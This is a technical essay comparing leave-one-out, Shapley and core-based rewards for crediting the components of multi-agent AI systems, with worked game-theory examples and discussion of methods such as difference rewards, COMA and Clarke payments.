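# Rewarding the components of an AI system by marginal contribution: incentive distortions, and how Shapley and core-based rewards compare

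## What is rewarded, and three ways of sharing credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result that the parts produced together. It comes up in machine learning whenever a developer trains several components (agents, models or modules) and can measure only what the whole system achieves. Reinforcement learning adjusts a component so that behaviour followed by a high reward becomes more likely. To train the components this way, the developer needs a rule that turns the system's single score into a reward for each one.

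Under a common rule, each component's reward is the value the system would lose without it. Two alternatives come from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how a group can divide what it produces together. The Shapley value is the average of what a component adds when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the group could form. The core is the set of divisions that give every subgroup at least what it could produce alone.

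### One score for four components

An AI research assistant might consist of four language models: a planner, two searchers and a writer. A user asks which of two drug trials enrolled more patients. The planner assigns one trial to each searcher. Each searcher reads web pages and returns a short report, and the writer compares the two enrollment figures. A checker then scores the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

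Real systems look much like this. In Anthropic's Research feature, one agent plans the research and creates others that search in parallel, according to the company's description quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a team with a Leader, several Searchers and an Answerer, in which the Leader can send out further waves of Searchers before the team answers.

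If the score is 0, the planner may have sent both searchers after the same trial, one searcher may have misread a table, or the writer may have swapped the two figures. The score is the same in each case. The simplest way to train the team is a shared reward, which gives every component the system's score. Sun and colleagues describe how this affects searchers. Their method runs the team several times on one question and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. Under a shared reward, every searcher in a run gets the same training signal, whether or not the Leader passed its report on. If all the runs get the same score, no searcher learns anything. A good report also gets no reward when the writer fails to use it.

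A component can also receive reward it did not earn. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of a Thinker, which drafts the reasoning, and a Solver, which gives the answer. On a set of mathematics problems, some Solvers did better alone than with their Thinker, yet a shared reward would reinforce both. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) treats this as a general weakness of rewards that arrive only at the end. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), in teams with a planner, the decision to start another searcher also deserves credit or blame.

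A developer cannot work out each agent's contribution from the system's scores alone, however many they collect. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that two systems can have identical agents and the same distribution of rewards even though one agent's output affects the reward in one system but not in the other. The developer also has to record what each agent did, or find out how the system performs without that agent.

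Some developers avoid the need to share credit. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to lead a team whose other members stayed frozen, so only the leader needed a reward. Others use a language model to judge each component's work. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a search agent's reward combines the final score, a mark for correct formatting and another language model's rating of its work. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a judge model rates the relevance and evidence in each report. The quality of these rewards depends on the judge's accuracy. Leave-one-out, Shapley and core-based rewards don't require a rating of each report, because they are calculated from the system's own performance with different components present.

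### The value of a group

$N$ is the set of all components, and $S$ is any subset of them. The coalition value $v(S)$ is the performance the system reaches when only the components in $S$ are present. For pools of language models, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, define it as the accuracy of a fixed collaboration method on a fixed task when run with exactly the models in $S$. The value of the empty set is a floor such as zero or chance performance.

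Two components $i$ and $j$ are complementary when each adds more if the other is present. In symbols, for every group $S$ that contains neither,

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\;\ge\;v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

They are redundant when the inequality is reversed. If all pairs are complementary, $v$ is supermodular and the game is convex; if all pairs are redundant, $v$ is submodular. Whether a pair is complementary or redundant depends as much on the task as on the components. The two searchers are complementary when the answer needs both trials, and redundant when the planner has sent them to find the same trial.

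Measuring $v(S)$ requires deciding what it means for an agent to be absent, and that choice can change how much credit an agent gets. Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish removal, which deletes the missing agents and runs whatever is left, from retention, which keeps them but averages over what they would usually produce. In their example, a router uses agent 1's answer 80 percent of the time and agent 2's otherwise. Suppose both answers are correct. Under removal, the router without agent 1 falls back on agent 2, which is also right, so agent 1 contributed 0. Under retention, agent 1 stays but its answer is redrawn. If it gets such questions right half the time and the router's odds stay fixed, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so its correct answer contributed 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

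Removing a component also requires that the reduced system still run. Li and colleagues compute no such reward for their Solver, because without it there is no final answer. Setting the value to 0 in that case would make the last component in any pipeline indispensable by definition. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, raise the more fundamental objection that a function of the set alone ignores the order in which agents act, which can change how the same set performs when agents build on one another's messages. They also found $v(S)$ noisy. Three gradings of the same material disagreed for at least one subset on 22 percent of 206 grading criteria, even with the agents' answers held fixed and the grading model on its most repeatable setting.

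### Three rules

The leave-one-out reward is the value of the full system minus its value without the component:

$$r_i = v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Feng and colleagues treat a component as helpful if its marginal contribution is positive, redundant if it is near zero and harmful if it is negative. Researchers in multi-agent learning usually use the name "difference reward" for a version computed on the agents' actual behaviour, with one agent's action removed or replaced by a fixed default.

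The Shapley reward is a component's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the $n$ components could be added:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Lloyd Shapley showed in the early 1950s that this formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions.

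The core is the set of ways to divide $v(N)$ that give every subgroup at least what it could produce alone. A division $x$ belongs to it if

$$\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)\ \text{ for every } S\subseteq N.$$

The core may contain many ways of dividing the system's value, one or none, depending on how much value smaller groups of components can produce on their own compared with the whole system. Shapley and core rewards sum to the system's value, a property called budget balance, but leave-one-out rewards generally do not.

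All three rules reduce a full table of coalition values to one number per component, which loses information. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that these fixed numbers can add up correctly for every subgroup only if the components never interact, meaning that each adds the same amount whichever others are present. When components do interact, a rule has to favour some comparisons over others. Leave-one-out uses only the comparison in which all the other components are present, so it takes $n+1$ evaluations of the system. Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions. For eight models, the largest pool that Feng and colleagues studied, leave-one-out takes 9 evaluations and exact Shapley takes 256.

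Because exact Shapley values take so much computation, some results that carry Shapley's name are actually about leave-one-out, and the two can differ a great deal. Feng and colleagues define a model's strength as its Shapley value but estimate it by leave-one-out, which is the last term of the Shapley sum without its weight of $1/n$. They report that the estimate tracks the exact value closely in their experiments. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also gives the Shapley formula, but computes each worker's credit by masking that one worker out of a finished run.

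### Three small games

Three games small enough to solve by hand show how much the rules can differ. In the both-needed game, two components produce 1 together and 0 alone. In the either-suffices game, either of two components produces 1 alone, and the two together also produce 1. In the specialist-and-duplicates game, a specialist needs at least one of two interchangeable helpers to produce 1. Game theorists call this the glove game, with one left glove and two right ones.

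| Game | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | every split of 1 with no negative share |
| Either-suffices | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | empty |
| Specialist-and-duplicates (specialist first) | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | only (1, 0, 0) |

In the both-needed game, removing either component reduces the value from 1 to 0, so each leave-one-out reward is 1 − 0 = 1. The Shapley reward averages a component's contribution over the two orders in which the components can be added. A component contributes 0 when added first and 1 when added second, so its reward is 1/2. The core contains every split in which the shares sum to 1 and neither share is below 0, the value a component produces alone.

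In the either-suffices game, removing either component leaves the full value of 1, so each leave-one-out reward is 1 − 1 = 0. Under Shapley, the first component to arrive adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again averages 1/2. The core requires giving each component at least 1, but the total is only 1, so no division is in the core.

In the specialist-and-duplicates game, the helpers produce nothing without the specialist, so the specialist's leave-one-out reward is 1 − 0 = 1. Either helper can replace the other, so each gets 1 − 1 = 0. The three components can arrive in six orders. A given helper adds 1 only in the order where the specialist comes first and that helper second, so its Shapley reward is 1/6. The specialist adds 1 whenever at least one helper is already there, which happens in four orders, so its Shapley reward is 2/3. In the core, the specialist and the first helper must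 receive at least 1 between them because they can produce 1 by themselves, which leaves nothing for the second helper. The same argument with the helpers swapped leaves nothing for the first, so the specialist receives the full 1.

The research assistant combines these patterns. Assume that a correct answer needs the planner, the writer and whatever the searchers must find. When the question needs both searchers, all four components are indispensable. Leave-one-out then gives each component 1, for a total of 4 on a result worth 1, while Shapley gives each 1/4 and the core allows any split without negative shares. When either searcher could find the answer, leave-one-out gives 1 each to the planner and the writer and 0 to each searcher. Under Shapley, a searcher now adds value only if it joins after the planner and the writer but before the other searcher. This happens in 2 of the 24 possible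 orders, so each searcher gets 1/12, and the planner and the writer get 5/12 each. In the core, the searchers get nothing, and the planner and the writer can divide the 1 in any nonnegative split.

### What the number is for

Whether (0, 0) is a bad reward for two redundant searchers depends on how the reward is used. It can be a learning signal that changes behaviour, a score for deciding whether to keep or prune a component, or a payment to an independent owner.

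When a reward is used as a learning signal, its overall level hardly matters, because a component learns from the differences between the rewards that follow its different actions. Adding 5 to all of them would change nothing. Feng and colleagues, for example, start from a leave-one-out reward for one trainable model, which is the team's score minus what the other models achieve without it. Their training method compares several runs on the same question, and the subtracted part cancels because it is identical in every run. The resulting update is exactly the one a shared reward would have produced. Learning signals also don't have to add up to a particular total. They need to rise when a component does something that helps the system, and there is a strong case that leave-one-out rewards do this, since the subtracted term does not depend on what the component does.

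A score is different, because the developer reads its level directly. Jiang and colleagues list diagnosing failures, comparing workflows and pruning agents among its applications. Developers need such scores because solo benchmark results are usually a poor guide to pruning a team. Across five pools of models, twelve collaboration methods and twelve datasets, Feng and colleagues compared each model's solo performance with its leave-one-out score, and found no significant relationship in 12 of 15 combinations of pool and type of method. But a leave-one-out score measures only the effect of removing one component. If two searchers are redundant, both score 0, but the developer can safely drop only one of them.

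A firm that hires agents from separate owners has to pay them within a budget, whereas a training program can hand out 4 units of reward for a result worth 1, since the reward is only a number in a calculation. Under leave-one-out, the firm would have to pay 2 out of an income of 1 in the both-needed game, and in the either-suffices game it would pay nothing to owners whose agents earned it 1. Owners can also leave and take their agents with them, and the core's inequalities describe this threat. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) addresses this setting by using the Shapley value as a basis for pricing among language-model agents that each pursue their own interest.

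### Where the rules are in dispute

In the both-needed game, leave-one-out gives each component twice its Shapley reward, which seems to contradict the criticism that it undercredits components that need each other. This criticism is stronger early in training. If the writer cannot yet use a report, the system scores 0 with or without a good searcher, so the searcher's leave-one-out reward is 0. Shapley and the core may do no better, because if every coalition scores 0, they have nothing to divide either. The comparison therefore depends on cases where some smaller group of components already works.

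A second dispute is over whether redundant components should score zero. Li and colleagues think a Thinker should not be encouraged if its Solver would have succeeded anyway, and they see the zero score as a cure for free-riding. Jiang and colleagues gave each role in a workflow an identical clone, saw the leave-one-out scores collapse, and consider this a defect of the measure. They disagree partly because Li and colleagues are training agents, while Jiang and colleagues are explaining a finished run.

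Components can also collude, raising their own rewards without improving the system. Two searchers that can each do a whole job might each settle into doing only half, which turns the either-suffices game into the both-needed game. Their combined leave-one-out reward rises from 0 to 2, although the system still earns 1 and has lost its backup. Their Shapley rewards stay at 1/2 each. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) argues more broadly that Shapley credit rules out free-riding and that an agent which duplicates another's work gets almost nothing. That is wrong as a general claim, because an exact duplicate in the either-suffices game receives 1/2. Supporters of the core care most about groups, and a core division leaves no subgroup able to do better by breaking away. But no such division exists when two interchangeable components can each do the whole job.

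## The case for leave-one-out rewards

The main argument for leave-one-out rewards is that they align each component's incentives with the system's. As long as the rest of the team stays the same, a component can raise its own reward only by raising the system's score. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) developed this argument at NASA's Ames Research Center in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They wanted to control large systems, such as constellations of satellites or the routers in a communication network, with little central coordination by having each part learn from its own reward. With badly chosen rewards, the parts would work against one another, much as drivers who each take their own fastest route end up in a traffic jam.

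Wolpert and Tumer proposed a difference reward they named the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. To calculate a component's reward, they take the record of everything the system did, set that component's part to a fixed value such as zero, and subtract the altered record's score from the original score. This requires only the record and the scoring function, so nobody has to simulate how events would have unfolded without the component.

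### Factoredness

Let $G(a_i,a_{-i})$ be the system's score when component $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others take actions $a_{-i}$. A difference reward has the form

$$r_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-D_i(a_{-i}),$$

where $D_i$ is the score with component $i$'s action removed or replaced by a fixed default. If the component switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, its reward changes by

$$\bigl[G(a_i',a_{-i})-D_i(a_{-i})\bigr]-\bigl[G(a_i,a_{-i})-D_i(a_{-i})\bigr]=G(a_i',a_{-i})-G(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

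The subtracted term, the system's score without the component, doesn't depend on the component's action. When the component changes its action, its reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the system's score. Wolpert and Tumer call rewards "factored" when a change in one component's behaviour raises that component's reward if and only if it raises the system's score.

The proof works for any $D_i$, including zero, so a shared reward is factored too. More generally, Wolpert and Tumer prove that a reward is factored if and only if, for any fixed behaviour of the other components, it is an increasing function of the system's score. A Shapley reward can fail to be factored because it also depends on how a component performs in smaller groups. Suppose a searcher starts writing reports that are more useful on their own but fit worse with a second searcher's reports. The first searcher's value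 on its own rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the second's stays at 0.2, and the pair's value falls from 1 to 0.8. The first searcher's leave-one-out reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but its Shapley reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so training on Shapley rewards would reinforce a change that hurt the system.

Factoredness only covers changes to one component at a time. A change that helps the system may still lower the other components' rewards, and two changes that would each help alone may do harm together. Factoredness therefore doesn't determine the outcome for a team of learners.

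### Learnability

A shared reward is also factored, so the reason to use a leave-one-out reward instead is to reduce noise. Suppose ten components each succeed half the time, independently, and the system's score is the number of successes. One component's success adds 1 to the score, while the combined results of the other nine vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a hundred components, that standard deviation would be about 5. This variation makes a component's own effect hard to detect under a shared reward. A leave-one-out reward removes the variation by subtracting the others' successes, which leaves 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

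Wolpert and Tumer measure this with learnability, which is how strongly a reward responds to the component's own behaviour divided by how strongly it responds to the behaviour of the other components. The subtraction doesn't change the numerator, because $D_i$ doesn't depend on the component's action. It shrinks the denominator when the other components affect the score in much the same way with or without the component. In the ten-component example, the denominator falls to zero.

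When components interact, their rewards usually have to keep some noise. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of two components that each choose a number and are scored on the product. Whether the first component should raise its number depends on whether the second component's number is positive. A reward based only on the first number would be free of noise, but it would sometimes push the component in the wrong direction.

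### The same average update as a shared reward

Many current methods train components by policy gradients. A component's policy $\pi_i$ gives a probability to each action it could take, and after each run the training algorithm makes the chosen action more likely in proportion to the reward. Under a shared reward, the average update is $\mathbb{E}[G\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i)]$, where $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. A leave-one-out reward subtracts $\mathbb{E}[D_i\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i)]$ from this. If the other components' actions don't react to component $i$'s, then for any given actions of theirs $D_i$ is a constant, and it contributes

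$$D_i\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i)=D_i\,\nabla\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)=D_i\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the derivative of their sum is zero. A subtracted term of this kind, called a baseline, changes how much the updates vary from run to run but not their average. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues proved this for teams of game-playing agents in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), and Li and colleagues proved it for language models.

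This result explains why a redundant component receives so little learning signal. Suppose either of two searchers can supply a figure, and the second finds it 90 percent of the time. If the first finds it with probability $p$, the system succeeds with probability $0.9+0.1p$, which is the expected shared reward. The first searcher's leave-one-out reward subtracts the 0.9 that the second achieves alone, leaving $0.1p$. Raising $p$ by 10 percentage points therefore adds only 0.01 to either reward, and would add nothing if the second searcher never failed. The signal is weak because the system's score barely depends on the first searcher, so a shared reward would not strengthen it on average. A developer who wants a reliable backup has to change the score, for example by switching off one searcher in some training runs.

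The same result weakens Li and colleagues' case for leave-one-out rewards as a cure for free-riding. By their theorem, a shared reward has the same average effect on a redundant Thinker as a leave-one-out reward. The two differ in individual runs. If the Solver always succeeds, the leave-one-out reward is always 0, whereas a shared reward of 1 reinforces whatever the Thinker happened to write, and these random updates cancel out only over many runs.

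Subtraction doesn't always reduce the noise, either. Li and colleagues prove that it does if, in a weighted average sense, the counterfactual score is closer to the best possible baseline than zero is. Suppose the Thinker makes no difference, and the Solver is right with probability $p$ whether or not it sees the Thinker's draft. The variance of the updates is then proportional to the average squared reward, which is $p$ under a shared reward and $2p(1-p)$ under leave-one-out if the Solver's solo attempt is a fresh sample. The subtraction therefore reduces noise on questions the Solver usually gets right and adds noise on those it usually gets wrong.

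Many methods for language models, including the one Li and colleagues use, also subtract the average reward over several runs on the same question. In this example, subtracting the average is enough to reduce the variance under a shared reward to $p(1-p)$, and using a fresh solo attempt as the counterfactual then doubles it. The noise argument is much stronger when the developer can compute the counterfactual from the same run. In the ten-component example, the other components' good or bad luck then appears in both scores and cancels.

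Equal average updates also don't guarantee equal results, because each update changes the policy from which the next run is drawn. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that gradient noise and the curvature of the objective don't fully determine how reinforcement learning proceeds. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) attributes the benefit of a baseline in natural policy gradient methods mainly to less aggressive updates. A team trained on leave-one-out rewards may therefore learn to behave differently from one trained on a shared reward, even though the two rewards would give any particular team the same update on average.

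### When the counterfactual depends on the action

Both the factoredness proof and the baseline proof require that the component's action not affect the subtracted score. Li and colleagues meet this condition for the Thinker because the Solver makes its solo attempt without seeing the Thinker's draft. A developer violates this condition by deleting one component's output but keeping the other components' responses to it.

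In the research assistant, a good plan leads the searchers to the right trials and the writer to a correct answer, while a bad plan leads to a wrong answer. To measure the planner's contribution, the developer deletes the plan and has the writer answer again from the searchers' existing reports. After a good plan those reports are good, so the score without the plan is still 1. The planner's reward is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 after a good plan and 0 − 0 = 0 after a bad one, so it learns nothing from the reward even though its plan decided the outcome.

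Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to remove everything the component affected, which they call its effect set. Here the developer would also delete the searchers' reports, and the planner would earn 1 for a good plan and 0 for a bad one. Rerunning the whole team without the plan would also work, because nothing in the rerun depends on what the planner wrote. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer warn in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the guarantee fails if a developer removes only an agent's own behaviour when that behaviour changes what other agents do later.

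The same problem arises when a task takes several steps. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) add up an agent's difference rewards over an episode and argue that the average update is the same as under a shared reward. Their proof treats the subtracted terms as independent of the agent's current action. The proof holds for single-step tasks, but in longer tasks the later terms depend on states of the environment that the action may have changed. Suppose one agent can open a door, and a second agent collects a reward of 1 in the next step if the door is open. The first agent's difference reward is 0 when it opens the door, because doing so earns nothing immediately, and 0 in the next step, because its action then makes no difference. It therefore gets no credit for opening the door, whereas a shared reward would have given it 1.

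### From default actions to COMA

A developer who replaces an action instead of removing it has to choose a default action to put in its place. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, point out that the reward is factored whatever default the developer picks. The choice still affects how noisy the reward is, and a suitable default can be hard to find. An empty report is a natural default for a searcher, but a car has no neutral steering angle, since driving straight ahead may cause a crash.

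Tumer and Wolpert's alternative is to subtract the average score over the actions the component might have taken:

$$r_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i')\,G(a_i',a_{-i}).$$

The "aristocrat utility" subtracts the average score over the component's possible outputs, instead of the score with a fixed default output. Under mild approximations, it has been shown to have the highest learnability of any difference reward. Suppose a searcher finds a figure 60 percent of the time, and the answer is right only when it does. With an empty report as the default, the searcher earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under the aristocrat utility, it earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for success and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 for failure. Success earns 1 more than failure under both rewards, so the incentive is the same. But the aristocrat utility averages 0 for every component, however important the component is, so it can't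 be used to decide which components to keep.

The aristocrat utility also depends on the policy it is used to train. Foerster and colleagues explain that this circularity is a problem for methods that learn a value for each action, because the values shift whenever the policy does. It is harmless with policy gradients, because the subtracted average is a baseline and does not change the expected update.

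Foerster and colleagues built their method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients or COMA, on this observation. They trained a separate network, called a critic, to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward when the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$. Each agent then learns from

$$A_i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid\tau_i)\,Q\bigl(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\bigr),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the history of what agent $i$ has observed and done. This is the aristocrat utility with estimated future reward in place of the immediate score. It gives credit for opening the door: if the agent opens it half the time, opening earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and leaving it shut earns −0.5.

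The critic also saves computation. Foerster and colleagues trained teams of units in the video game StarCraft, where they couldn't replay a battle exactly with one action changed. Their critic takes the other agents' actions as input and estimates the value of each action available to one agent in a single pass. It can use information about the whole battlefield because it is needed only during training. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls COMA the canonical example of a widely used approach.

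COMA depends on the accuracy of its critic. Castellini and colleagues object that $Q$ is hard to learn because the critic trains partly on its own changing estimates. They prefer to estimate the immediate reward, which is easier but gives no credit to the agent that opens the door. COMA's sum over possible actions is also impractical for a continuous choice such as a steering angle. Foerster and colleagues suggested averaging over randomly sampled actions instead. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, argues that the critic may have had little training on random actions, and replaces them with one drawn from the agent's own past experience. Huang also argues that random samples bias the gradient. The baseline proof implies that they don't, because an independently sampled action leaves the average update unchanged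 even if the critic's estimate for it is badly wrong, though a poor estimate does add noise.

### Groves and Clarke payments

Economists arrived at the same subtraction while trying to get people to report their preferences honestly. In the early 1970s, Theodore Groves and Edward Clarke described the payments now named after them. Each participant reports how much every possible decision is worth to it, and an organiser picks the decision with the highest reported total. A Groves payment gives each participant the value that the others reported for the chosen decision, minus an amount that doesn't depend on its own report. The payment plus the participant's own benefit equals the total value of the decision minus a term the participant can't influence. The participant therefore wants the organiser to maximise the true total, and it can do no better than report honestly, whatever the others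 report.

A Clarke payment is a Groves payment that subtracts the highest total the others could have reached without the participant. If everyone is honest, each participant ends up with $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, which is its leave-one-out reward.

Suppose two agents want the same hour of computing time, which is worth 5 to agent A and 3 to agent B. The organiser gives the hour to A and charges it 3, the value B would have got if A weren't there. A gains 2, which is the difference between the total value with A (5) and without A (3). A can't lower its price by exaggerating, and it would lose the hour if it claimed less than 3. If B claimed 6, it would win the hour but pay 5 for something worth 3 to it.

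A report in this setting corresponds to an action in training. Both guarantees hold because the participant can't influence the subtracted term, but they cover only a single participant, and a group can sometimes gain by coordinating false reports. Wolpert and Tumer thought their systems didn't need devices to elicit honesty, since the designer controls the agents' entire "psychology". That is reasonable when one developer trains every component. If the agents belong to separate owners, each with private information about what its agent can do, eliciting honest reports becomes a substantial advantage of leave-one-out rewards.

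### Rewards that do not add up

Supporters of leave-one-out rewards don't consider their lack of budget balance a flaw in training, because nobody has to fund the rewards. Requiring the rewards to add up to the system's total value can also distort incentives.

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) simulated 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. In one version, only one night had value, and with $x$ visitors it was worth $7x\,e^{-x/6}$, which is highest when six agents come. One reward they tested divided the night's value equally among its visitors, so the rewards added up to the total value.

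With six visitors, the night is worth 15.45. A seventh visitor reduces this to 15.26, but an equal split gives it 2.18, and it would earn nothing on any other night, so it has a reason to come. So does every agent after it, until the bar is so crowded that the night is worth almost nothing. Under leave-one-out, the seventh visitor earns 15.26 − 15.45 = −0.19 and does better to choose another night. In the simulation, equal shares led to worse attendance patterns than either leave-one-out or a shared reward.

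Rewards that add up to the system's score don't have to fail in this way. Dividing the total equally among all 168 agents, wherever they went, would be budget-balanced and factored. But each agent's reward would then be a scaled-down shared reward, with all the noise that the subtraction is meant to remove. Rewards that change by exactly as much as the system's score, as leave-one-out rewards do, can't always add up to it. In the both-needed game, if such rewards sum to 0 whenever at least one component fails to do its part, they must sum to 2 when both succeed, although the score is only 1.

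## The case for Shapley rewards

A component's leave-one-out reward depends on which other components happen to be present. In the either-suffices game, each component earns 0 because the other is there. If the developer hadn't added the second component, the first would earn 1 for the same work. Supporters of Shapley rewards think a component's credit shouldn't depend on this kind of accident.

Their alternative starts from a team that grows one component at a time, with each newcomer receiving the value it adds. These rewards always sum to the system's value, but they depend on the order. In the specialist-and-duplicates game, the specialist gets 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins last. Leave-one-out treats every component as the last to join, which is how Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, describe the credit that COMA gives each agent. Only one component can really be last,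 so leave-one-out rewards generally don't add up to the system's value. The Shapley reward averages over all $n!$ orders instead:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. This is the formula given earlier, written out order by order.

### The four axioms

Shapley's 1953 paper derived this average from a list of conditions, or axioms, that a fair rule should meet. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) gives the list in its usual modern form, with the value of the empty group set to 0:

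- Efficiency: the rewards sum to $v(N)$. This is budget balance under another name.
- Symmetry: two components get the same reward if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a component that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the system's score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each reward is the same weighted sum of the rewards under those two scores.

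Shapley originally used three axioms. The first, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, required that if only the members of some group affect the value, their rewards sum to what that group produces. This covers both the efficiency and null player axioms. Linearity lets a developer calculate credit on each benchmark question and average the results, which gives the same answer as calculating credit from the average score.

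Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, and the proof also shows how Shapley and leave-one-out rewards are related. Take an all-or-nothing game, in which a group produces 1 if it includes every member of some set $R$ and 0 otherwise. Components outside $R$ add nothing, so they get 0. The members of $R$ are interchangeable, so they split the 1 equally and get $1/|R|$ each. Every other game is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games, where the weight on $R$ is the value that $R$ produces beyond what its smaller subgroups already account for:

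$$c_R=v(R)-\sum_{S\subsetneq R}c_S.$$

Linearity then settles the reward in every game:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{R\ni i}\frac{c_R}{|R|}.$$

Leave-one-out rewards have almost the same form as Shapley rewards, $r_i=\sum_{R\ni i}c_R$, but they give each member of $R$ the whole of $c_R$ instead of an equal share. In the both-needed game, the only nonzero weight is the 1 on the pair, so each component gets 1 under leave-one-out and 1/2 under Shapley. In the either-suffices game, each component has a weight of 1 by itself and the pair has a weight of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the second component adds nothing to the first. Each component therefore gets 1 − 1 = 0 under leave-one-out and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 under Shapley.

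Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity. It fails only efficiency, which requires the rewards to sum to the total value the components produce together. The axioms therefore favour Shapley over leave-one-out only when the rewards need to sum to that total, which matters for payments but usually not for training.

A developer could also make leave-one-out rewards add up to the system's total value by spreading the surplus or shortfall equally, but this violates the null player axiom. If a third component that does nothing joins the both-needed game, the leave-one-out rewards are (1, 1, 0), which exceed the total value by 1. Subtracting 1/3 from each gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), so the idle component gets a negative reward because of a surplus that the other two created.

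### Young's theorem

Linearity is convenient, but fairness doesn't obviously require it. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young 1982) replaces both linearity and the null player axiom with a condition called strong monotonicity. If a component adds at least as much to every group in one game as in another game with the same components, its reward in the first game must be at least as high. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric, budget-balanced rule that meets this condition, and published the theorem in a journal in 1985.

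The proof uses an even weaker assumption, that a component's reward depends only on its own marginal contributions, meaning the amounts it adds to each possible group. Young starts with games in which all components are interchangeable, so symmetry and budget balance determine the rewards. Young then adds all-or-nothing terms one at a time. A component outside a term's group makes the same marginal contributions with or without that term, so its reward can't change. The components that belong to every term's group are interchangeable, so they must split whatever remains equally. There is therefore only one possible set of rewards at each stage.

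The theorem also rules out scaling all the leave-one-out rewards by the same factor to make them add up to the system's worth. Suppose the both-needed game has a third component that always contributes 1, whichever others are present. The system is worth 2 and the leave-one-out rewards are (1, 1, 1), so each component gets 2/3 after scaling. If the first two components instead work independently and produce 1/2 each, the system is still worth 2, but the leave-one-out rewards are (1/2, 1/2, 1), which need no scaling. The third component's reward rises from 2/3 to 1 because the other two no longer depend on each other, though its own contribution hasn't changed. Its Shapley reward is 1 in both cases.

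Strong monotonicity is also the usual argument that Shapley rewards give good incentives, because a component's reward can't fall when it becomes more useful to every group. Unscaled leave-one-out rewards have this property too. The property doesn't cover a component that becomes more useful to some groups and less useful to others, and in that case Shapley rewards can give bad incentives.

### Game-playing agents

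Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning adopted the Shapley value as an alternative to methods such as COMA. An early example is *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which trains networks to estimate how much an agent's action adds to a group of other agents. The input contains the actions of the agents in the group, with zeros in place of everyone else's. Averaging the estimates over randomly drawn groups approximates the agent's Shapley value, and each agent learns to choose actions that raise its own.

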